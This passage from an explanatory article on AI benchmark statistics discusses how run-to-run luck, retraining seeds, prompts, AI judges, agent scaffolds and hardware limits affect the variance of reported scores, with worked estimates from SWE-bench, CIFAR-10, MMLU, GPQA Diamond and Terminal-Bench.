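so the difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the average of 5w − 5w² over the tasks. Because w lies between 0 and 1/4, this expression is never less than 3.75w. W is therefore at most the difference divided by 3.75. The expression also curves downward, so its average can't exceed its value at the average w, which gives a lower limit.

For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, pass@5 is 52.9% and pass^5 is 15.5%. The difference of 0.374 puts W between 0.081 and 0.100. Independent luck on each task should therefore give the run scores a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the observed value is 1.5. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, pass@5 is 76.2% and pass^5 is 49.1%, which imply a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed value is 1.1. Independent luck is enough to explain both observed values. But ten runs give an imprecise estimate of variance,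 so a shift shared by all tasks in a run could have gone undetected, even with a standard deviation of 2 points for the first agent or 1.5 for the second.

Setting the temperature to zero left the deviation unchanged for two of the six agents and raised it for the other four. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs of a task typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero, which is still very early in a long attempt. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens. One then searched for a piece of code in a file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. So a low temperature doesn't reliably turn answer variance into question variance for agents like these, although it did on CRUXEval.

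Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. At the median deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true improvement of 2 points with 80% probability takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. These run counts are based only on the variation between repeated answers, so they apply to comparisons on these 500 tasks. A claim about other software issues also has to account for how the gap between agents varies with the choice of tasks, and more runs don't reduce that variation.

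### The effect common to a whole repeat

A more direct way to look for shared shifts is to give each repeat its own term in a statistical model. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) did this for six tests of 50 to 109 questions each, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets. It compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared 12 models under a common prompt, with up to 30 repeats per combination. On one test, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If the scores are roughly normal, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise this to about 95%.

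They then divided the variance of individual results among several factors in a fixed order, starting with the test and the system and ending with the number of tokens used. These factors accounted for about three quarters of the variance, mostly because questions differed in difficulty and because different tests and questions suited different systems. The effect shared by all results in the same repeat accounted for 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models.

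The residual was 24.8% of the variance among strategies and 26.7% among models. Potatmitis and colleagues describe it as unexplained by any factor they could observe. Most of it is probably chance, because their model has no term for one system's result on one question in one repeat. Whatever makes a model succeed on a question today and fail on it tomorrow therefore ends up in the residual. For single scores, this variation is called the within-rate variance, and a quarter of the total is close to what Zhou and colleagues found on LeetCode.

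The repeat effect is small, and independent luck alone would produce some of it, because the average over about 85 questions varies between repeats. If the published shares are sums of squares credited in sequence, as the fixed order suggests, luck would give the repeat term roughly 0.3% of the variance. That leaves about 0.9% for strategies and 0.3% for models as possible evidence of real shared shifts.

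Shares this small can still matter for a score. The results on the model side average about 50%, so a single result has a total variance of about 0.25. A 0.3% share of that is 0.00075, which corresponds to a shared shift with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. For the strategies, whose results average about 29%, the same calculation gives roughly 4 points. On a test of 100 questions, a shift of 2.7 points adds about as much variance to the score as luck does.

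These shifts would be larger than any needed to explain the SWE-bench runs, and the evidence for them is weaker. The paper gives no margin of error for the repeat shares, and each share pools dozens of combinations, so a few unstable ones could account for most of the excess. One of the six tests also used another AI model as the judge, and that model's inconsistency would count as variation between runs. Repeats of an unchanged set-up therefore give at most tentative evidence of a shared shift.

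## How much does the success rate change when a model is trained again?

In the repeated runs on LeetCode and SWE-bench, each model stayed the same and only its answers varied. A new training run starts from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually uses the data in a different order. The resulting model answers every question in a benchmark run, so retraining is a shared draw, like the choice of a prompt template.

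Whether the variance from retraining belongs in an error bar depends on whether the claim is about a particular model or the procedure used to train it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, where they call a particular trained model an artifact. Someone choosing between two released models will use exactly those models, so retraining adds nothing to the error. A researcher who says that a new data set produces better models is making a claim about the procedure, and one training run provides only one sample of the models it can produce.

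In Wang's training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the gap of 3.5 standard errors is strong evidence that one trained model is better than the other at tasks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that the same training method would produce the better model again if Wang repeated both training runs.

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times from scratch to support claims about training recipes. Their method randomly samples both training runs and test examples with replacement, recalculates the average score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages includes the error from having a limited number of runs and of examples. When a modification starts from an already trained model, they compare the original and modified versions of each run, so random variation from the original training largely cancels.

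Let V be the shared-condition variance, which here is the variance of the average success rate across training runs. The binomial error bar leaves out almost all of V, so it is a reasonable measure of the uncertainty in a training recipe's success rate only if V is small compared with the binomial variance, m(1−m)/n.

### Sixty thousand image classifiers

The clearest measurement of V comes from image recognition, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths and tested every copy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes such as cats and trucks. With the longest training, 64 passes through the training data (epochs), accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a difference of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

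Nearly all of this variation came from chance on individual images. If errors on different images were independent, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value was slightly higher. From that excess, Jordan's estimator gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points for the true rate, meaning the accuracy on the whole population of such images. V is then about a twentieth of the variance of the scores.

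Individual pairs of images show the same independence. For example, the networks got one image right in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, the networks would get both right in 21.97% of runs, and they did so in 21.83%. Among almost 50 million pairs, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points.

In the split-half check, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images averaged only 0.02 points above the mean of all runs on the other half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A researcher who trained many copies and kept the one with the highest score would mostly be choosing one that got lucky on those images.

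The binomial standard error at this accuracy is 0.230 points. Jordan finds that this overstates the variance between training runs scored on the same test images by a factor of about 2.5. For a new training run scored on new test images, adding V raises the standard error only to 0.232 points, so the binomial estimate is almost exactly right.

Jordan also explains the size of the luck on individual images. Suppose a fraction q of the trained networks put an image in class A, and the rest put it in class B. The networks are calibrated as a group if, among all images with that q, a fraction q belong to class A. A random network then misclassifies such an image with probability q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q), while the variance of a single result is q(1−q). The variance is half the error rate, so if errors are independent, the variance of the score on n images is the error rate divided by 2n. When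 errors are rare, this is about half the binomial value. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly.

### Trainings that do differ in quality

V was large in several other cases measured with the same methods. For example, after only 4 epochs of training, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, but independent errors alone would have produced 0.22. The true rate therefore had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and runs that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other.

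Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller data set, can be unstable as well. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the true rate across runs was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large. The test has 1,725 sentence pairs, so the binomial standard error is at most 1.2 points. A binomial error bar from one BERT-Large run would therefore badly understate how much the next run might differ.

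V also depends on the test. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on several sets of images. The true rate varied by 0.034 points on the standard test photographs, but by 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. The runs may differ more on drawings because the training data hardly constrains how a network handles them, though Jordan treats the cause as unknown.

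Across these networks, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places. The networks that did better on one were therefore not simply better overall. A training run that happens to do well on one kind of question may not do well on another, so an evaluator can't measure V on one benchmark and use that value for another.

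A large change in V can raise the standard deviation of the scores only slightly. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, while the estimated V rose about fivefold.

### Language models trained from scratch

Few researchers can afford to train a language model many times. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters (weights) on 210 billion tokens each. They changed only the starting weights, not the order of the data, so their results may understate the variation. In Jordan's experiments, changing only the starting weights produced the full spread after 64 epochs, but after 4 epochs the standard deviation was 0.38 points instead of the full 0.45.

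Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval. However, they compare the standard deviation between seeds with the half-width of the interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. If we divide the half-widths by 1.96, the standard deviation between seeds exceeds the binomial standard error on five of the 14 tests.

They also did not subtract luck on individual questions, but their figures still set limits on V. Let b be the binomial standard error and s the standard deviation between seeds on the same questions. Then s² is V plus the variance from luck on individual questions, which is between zero and b². V therefore lies between s² − b² (or zero, if that is negative) and s². The variance for a new training run on new questions is b² + V, so the standard error lies between the larger of b and s and √(b² + s²). The table applies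 this to eight of the tests. The published figures are averages over 21 checkpoints, and the limits ignore the error in estimating s from ten seeds.

| Test | Binomial standard error (points) | Deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error for a new training run and new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 to 1.61 |
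| MMLU, completion format | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| MMLU, standard format | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| MATH | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

For a claim about the training recipe, the binomial error bar is at most 15% too narrow on the first three tests, but on the last three the true standard error is at least 1.5 times the binomial one.

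The two rows for MMLU use the same questions and the same models. In the standard format, a model picks one of the letters A to D, and these models scored 25.9%, about what guessing would give. In the completion format, the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Seed variation is higher in the standard format, perhaps because a model that hasn't learned the format favours one letter. Its score would then depend on how often that letter is correct, and the preference would affect thousands of questions together.

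Wang's test does allow for luck on individual questions. He compares the results of two training seeds question by question and counts how often they differ significantly. If seeds differ only by independent luck, about 5% of pairs should be significant at the 5% level. The share was higher on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag. This agrees with the table, but it may not be independent evidence, because Wang thanks Madaan for supplying question-level data.

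HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, has one of the steadiest average scores across training runs, because changes in the answers to individual questions average out. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual answers change, using 45 newly trained models and five existing ones, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their error during training.

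In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) used eight seeds of the largest PolyPythia to measure how much results on each question vary between training runs. The variation was greatest on HellaSwag, even after they allowed for its middling success rates. They suggest that HellaSwag's wrong options are so plausible that a tiny shift in the model's probabilities changes its answer.

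The study's comparison with sampling noise is less convincing. It divides each question's standard deviation between seeds by √(p(1−p)) and treats ratios above 0.32 as more than binomial sampling would produce. But 0.32 is 1/√10, which is right for an average of ten independent results, and the formula uses the spread of single results. For independent right-or-wrong answers with a constant success rate, the ratio would be about 1, and even HellaSwag's median is only 0.62. Some of the published deviations are also too small to come from right-or-wrong answers, so they probably describe the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The study shows which questions are sensitive to the seed, but it doesn't measure whether they change together, which V depends on.

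More recent pretraining studies also report mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was fixed, though accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial symbol sequences helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Without this stage, the average score ranged from 54.0% to 54.5% across three seeds. Adding it raised each seed's score by 1.7 to 1.9 points.

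On BLiMP, a grammar test, the same study found that the extra stage changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed. Without that stage, scores differed by 1.6 points between seeds. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, so its binomial standard error is at most 0.19 points. The raw deviation between seeds is at least 0.8 points, so luck on individual pairs can explain very little of it. The pairs come from only 67 templates, and a model that does badly on one template may get many pairs wrong.

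*ReScraper* (2026) gives an example of a well-supported claim about a recipe. It compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, with five 400-million-parameter models for each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst model from the first method beat the best from the second. There was no need to subtract luck on individual questions from these standard deviations, because that luck is part of the error in comparing the methods on this set of tests. A claim about other tests would also have to allow for the choice of questions.

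### Fine-tuned language models

In one fine-tuning study, changing the seed moved the score more than any change to the data or the recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The questions were the same each time, and the model always output its most probable token, so the spread came from training.

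Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as about twice the sampling error, which they estimate at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. They seem to be comparing the range of 7.7 points with the half-width of a 95% interval. The standard deviations are 4.4 points for training and about 1.7 for sampling, a ratio of roughly two and a half. The two researchers did not subtract the variance from luck on individual questions, but subtracting even the whole sampling variance would leave a standard deviation of about 4.0 points.

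The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three seeds, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even at the lower end, at least 1.5 points would remain after the subtraction, so a shared effect of some size is likely for this configuration.

The low-scoring model scored low because it often failed to write its answer on the requested final line. This happened on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two models. Its logic score was 35.6%, compared with 56.2% and 54.0%. The overall score averages three subjects, so the lower logic score accounts for about nine tenths of the gap to the first model. A single change in how a model responds can alter many answers in the same direction. In one comparison between seeds, the model recognised 84.7% of the "true" statements as true with one seed but only 17.3% with the other,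 because it answered "unknown" instead.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 training runs of each recipe to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. Other measures were much steadier. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), by contrast, found that measures of cognitive bias varied more between three seeds than MMLU accuracy did.

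The variation also differs between recipes on the same benchmark. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), one fine-tuning recipe scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on TriviaQA over three seeds, while another scored between 66.5% and 69.9% over four. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, reports standard deviations over three training seeds, mostly between one and three points but reaching 6.9 on programming. Sampling noise has not been removed from any of these figures, so part of each spread is luck on individual questions.

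*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of a small model for Latin texts, found that the standard deviation across three training seeds was similar to the half-width of its 95% intervals for the choice of test sentences. That half-width is about two standard errors, so the standard deviation from retraining was about twice that from sampling the test sentences.

### When the binomial bar is a fair guide to retraining

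The intraclass correlation r = V/(m(1−m)) allows these results to be compared on one scale, because the effective number of questions with a single training run cannot exceed 1/r. If a benchmark has far fewer than 1/r questions, the binomial error bar is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would vary with a new training run and new questions. If it has 1/r questions, the true standard error is about 41% larger than the binomial one.

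| Recipe and test | Questions in the test | Deviation of the true rate between trainings (points) | Limit on the effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 64 epochs, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.033 | About 480,000 |
| 7-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag | 10,042 | At most 0.21 | At least 48,000 |
| 7-billion-parameter models, BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | At least 0.68 | At most 4,500 |
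| BERT-Large, sentence pairs | 1,725 | 2.08 | At most 580 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen model, Greek questions | 1,000 | At least 4.0 | At most 120 |

The figures for language models are rough, especially the last row, which is based on three training runs, but the limits differ by a factor of several thousand, so no single correction to the binomial error bar would work for every training recipe. The error bar works best after long, stable training, on a test that resembles the training data and has at most a few thousand questions. It is likely to be too narrow for short or unstable fine-tuning, for an answer format that the model has barely learned, and for very long tests such as BLiMP.

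Retraining matters even more in a comparison of two recipes, because neither pairing the results by question nor averaging repeated answers reduces V. If the true rate of each recipe varies by half a point between independent trainings, the gap between them varies by 0.7 points. This is about three times the 0.22 points that the choice of questions contributed in Wang's close comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Only training each recipe more times reduces this part of the error, and averaging over R runs of each recipe divides its variance by R.

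No one knows whether V is large for the biggest current models. Haupt and colleagues note that no public set of repeated trainings exists at that scale, and that larger models could be more or less sensitive to the seed. This gap affects claims about how to train such models, but not the error bar for a released model's own score.

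## How much does the success rate change with prompts, judges and test set-ups?

A released model's score on a whole benchmark run can shift when evaluators change the prompts, the judges that mark its answers, or the software and hardware it runs on, even though the model itself stays the same. Measured shifts range from less than one percentage point to almost 30, and the large ones tend to affect particular models rather than all models alike.

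### One formula for several sources

Psychologists met the same problem when several people marked a test. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in 1972, estimates how well a score generalizes to other conditions that the tester considers equally acceptable. It extends the two-term split to any number of sources of variance.

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on n questions with k prompts and j judges, and collects r results for every combination. Each result is an overall mean plus several random effects. The question, the prompt and the judge each have an effect of their own. Combinations of them have further effects, called interactions. For example, a prompt may help on some questions and hurt on others, or an instruction may make one judge stricter but not another. If all these effects are independent, the variance of the average score is

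V(Q)/n + V(P)/k + V(J)/j + V(QP)/(nk) + V(QJ)/(nj) + V(PJ)/(kj) + V(QPJ)/(nkj) + W/(nkjr).

V(Q) is the between-question variance, V(P) and V(J) are the shared-condition variances for prompts and judges, and the terms with two or three letters are interactions. W is the within-rate variance. The formula divides each component by the number of times the evaluator samples it. For example, a design with n questions and k prompts has nk question-prompt pairs, so V(QP) is divided by nk. With only one prompt, adding questions does not reduce V(P)'s contribution, as in the formula for one success rate shared by the whole run.

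A component that looks negligible in a single answer can therefore cause most of the error in the average. Suppose questions account for 43% of the variance of a single answer, the choice of prompt for 0.5%, and luck and question-specific effects of the prompt for the rest. If n questions all use the same prompt, averaging reduces the questions' contribution to 43/n but leaves the prompt's at 0.5. The two are equal at 86 questions, and at 500 the prompt contributes almost six times as much as the choice of questions.

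The table shows the standard errors for a model that averages 60%. The prompt accounts for 0.5% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.5 points between prompts.

| Design | Answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one prompt | 500 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 questions, one prompt | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 500 questions, a quarter with each of four prompts | 500 | 2.8 |
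| 500 questions, all with each of four prompts | 2,000 | 2.4 |

Splitting the questions among four prompts costs no extra answers, yet it helps more than a benchmark ten times as long.

### Safety ratings, MMLU and AI judges

Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates these components for several kinds of test. The figures here are from the 17 November 2026 version and differ from those in earlier versions.

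The safety test used AILuminate, a benchmark on which AI judges decide whether a model's response to a risky request is acceptable. Four models each responded to 36 requests, and Messing dropped three of the responses, leaving 141. Three judges rated every response eight times under each of five wordings of the judging instructions. The MMLU test needed no judge because its questions are multiple-choice. Three models answered 200 questions under four prompts and three temperatures, eight times each.

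| Safety ratings: source | Share of the variance of the average | MMLU: source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Question, within a category | 72.2% |
| Response, within a category | 20.8% | Interaction of question and model | 10.5% |
| Interaction of response and judge | 16.7% | Category of question | 7.7% |
| Interaction of wording and judge | 12.4% | Model | 6.7% |
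| Each other source | Under 5% | All terms with the prompt | 2.7% |

These are shares after division by the number of draws. In the safety ratings, the judge component makes up 44% of the variance of the average, but at most about 1.3% of the variance of a single rating. Its share is larger in the average because the formula divides it by only 3, while dividing the interaction of response and judge by 141 × 3, or 423. Messing describes the noise in repeated ratings as large for a single response, but it contributes less than 0.5% to the variance of the average.

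Messing then used the components to project the standard error of other designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The published shares imply that three judges with one wording would reduce the standard error by roughly 40%, and three wordings with one judge by less than 20%. Wording has a negligible effect when averaged over judges, so it matters here mainly because the judges react to it differently.

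In this safety test and in a test of rating political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those from the full formula, so an evaluator would have to multiply them by 2.1 to 3.3 to correct them. The correction is rough, because three judges are too few to show precisely how much judges vary in general. Dropping any one of the three left the judge-related share between 68% and 83%.

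On MMLU, adding questions helps most. The prompt's share of the variance is low partly because the design averages over four prompts, whose scores ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. With one prompt, the share would be about 10%. Messing also simulated ways to divide a fixed number of answers among questions, prompts and repeats. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used all 200 questions before adding prompts. When the number of answers was large, that plan also had about half the error of asking each question once under one prompt, which can't improve after the questions run out.

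Coverage falls most clearly in Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Three AI judges, each with five prompts, rated 4,676 pairs of responses. If an evaluator uses one judge and one prompt, the 95% interval works reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs it contains the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between the combinations would be enough to cause this. Intervals from the full formula had coverage of at least 95% at every sample size.

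### Prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond

Differences in scores between prompts reflect chance as well as any effect of the prompts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures.

At a score of 77%, the binomial standard error for 198 questions is 3.0 points. But every setting used the same questions, so if the settings had no real effect, the scores would differ only through luck in the answers. If luck accounts for half the variance of a single answer, each score has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores would then be 4.3 points for four settings and 6.0 points for eight. If luck accounts for only a quarter of the variance, as in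 the LeetCode experiment, these gaps would be 3.1 and 4.3 points.

These calculations assume one run per setting, and averaging several runs would make the expected ranges smaller. But Epoch AI also saw variation of this size when it repeated the same implementation, and found no significant differences between the settings. Luck can therefore explain much, and perhaps all, of the range. The test is too small to show that prompts don't matter, since real shifts of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

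### Scaffolds

An agent's prompt is only one part of its scaffold, often called a harness, which also manages the conversation history and controls when the agent stops. Some reported effects of changing the scaffold are very large. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

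Such figures are hard to interpret without reruns, because ten runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared changes of scaffold with plain reruns. Liu and Han ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 easier ones. On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of the outcomes, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. If 13% of outcomes flip between two runs of 45 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

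On the larger set, eight of the 12 pairwise differences between scaffolds had 90% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero. A single run can mislead, however. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

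Liu and Han did find real effects for particular combinations of scaffold and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably came from a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Responses hit the limit in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed.

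Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences in a pre-registered comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, but it falls to 14 if attempts disrupted by a software defect are counted as failures instead of excluded. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The effect of the scaffold again differed significantly between models.

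The effect of a time limit can also be mistaken for the effect of a scaffold. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from Terminus 2 being slower and running out of time.

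Whether the scaffold matters more than the model depends on which scaffolds and models the evaluator compares. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing the scaffold for one model raised the score by 11.0 points, while changing the model raised it by only 5 to 6 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which combines many agent benchmarks, the range of average effects was 5.2 times as wide for models as for scaffolds. These results are compatible because two closely matched models may differ by less than two scaffolds do, even if the full range of effects is much wider for models.

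### Machines and serving providers

An agent's success rate can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest ones.

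Under the strictest resource limits, the system stopped any task that even briefly exceeded its allowance, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Allowing three times the specified resources reduced this to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the score rose faster than the errors fell, since agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase raised the score by only 1.54 points.

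The provider that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score differed between providers. Some providers rejected requests or cut off long answers, which Epoch AI counted as wrong in this experiment. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the provider, so all three levels of effort performed the same. An evaluator should correct faults like these rather than average over them, because adding a variance term would widen the error bar but leave the score too low.

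### Which shifts cancel when two models share a set-up?

If a prompt lowers every model's score by 3 points, it doesn't change the gap between two models that both use it. If it lowers one score by 5 points and the other by 1, the gap changes by 4. For two models tested on the same questions with the same prompts and judges, the effects common to all models cancel. The variance of the gap is then

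2 × [V(MQ)/n + V(MP)/k + V(MJ)/j + the higher interactions and luck, each divided by its number of draws],

where V(MP) is the variance of the prompt effects specific to one model, and V(MQ) and V(MJ) are the same for questions and judges.

In Liu and Han's results, for example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.2% on the 445 tasks with Claude Code and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 69.7%, a gap of 8.5 points. Switching both models to OpenCode lowered the first score by 8.1 points and the second by 3.1, so the gap shrank by 5 points to 3.5. The 5-point change has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so some of it may be due to luck.

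Testing two models with the same scaffold may remove little of the variance in the gap between their scores, because the shift a scaffold causes in all models is often smaller than its effects on individual models. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effect of each scaffold over nine models was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, about the size of the variation between reruns, but Claude Haiku 4.5's scores with different scaffolds were 5.3 points apart. Messing estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scaffold effects specific to a model have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models with the same scaffold would therefore have a standard deviation of 4.9 points from this source alone. When Messing included this variation, the intervals of all 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard overlapped.

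Comparing models under the same memory limit also doesn't remove the limit's effect if the models work differently. For one statistical task, Anthropic found that some models first install large software packages and run out of memory, while others write the calculation from scratch and succeed. And if two developers each use their own machines, a small lead may only reflect better hardware.

Judges differ in which systems they favour, too. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine AI judges score the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5. With 30 questions and one judge, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable. With unlimited questions, the threshold would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points, because a judge that favours one system favours it on every set of questions. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers, and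 their median was 0.28 points. The thresholds are somewhat high because the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one.

Asking judges which of two answers is better removed nearly all of this disagreement about systems. But the judges then favored the answer shown first, which raised that system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points. This shift cancels out if judges see every pair in both orders.

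### Is a prompt or scaffold a random draw?

Evaluators choose prompts and scaffolds deliberately. If a benchmark's official protocol fixes them, they add no variance to the score, and a claim about that protocol needs no wider error bar. Messing accepts this point for a fixed panel of judges, where intervals from the full formula are too wide and cover the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

The second part of the objection is that a random draw needs a population, and no one has defined the population of acceptable prompts. In the MMLU test, Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many of their responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The result depends heavily on a decision the evaluator makes before calculating anything. Kishore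 (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests fixing the marking criteria first and varying only features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the descriptions. Under this approach, a prompt that adds a criterion is a different test.

People rarely use a score only to describe how a model performs under one protocol. They conclude that one model is better at programming than another, and then use it with their own prompts and tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this difference in purpose matters on nine agent benchmarks. They calculated reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models compared across scaffolds. Unlimited tasks would have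 raised the reliability for models by at most 0.10. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the figures for models are imprecise, but the contrast is large.

Official protocols also leave some test conditions unspecified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specified memory and processing power for each task but not how strictly to enforce them. Anthropic found that its own system stopped tasks that the leaderboard's system would have allowed to continue, and its scores didn't match the leaderboard's. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method and sets time, processor and memory limits that should not affect the scores. This removes a source of variation with little downside, whereas testing with a single fixed scaffold doesn't show how the models would compare under another.

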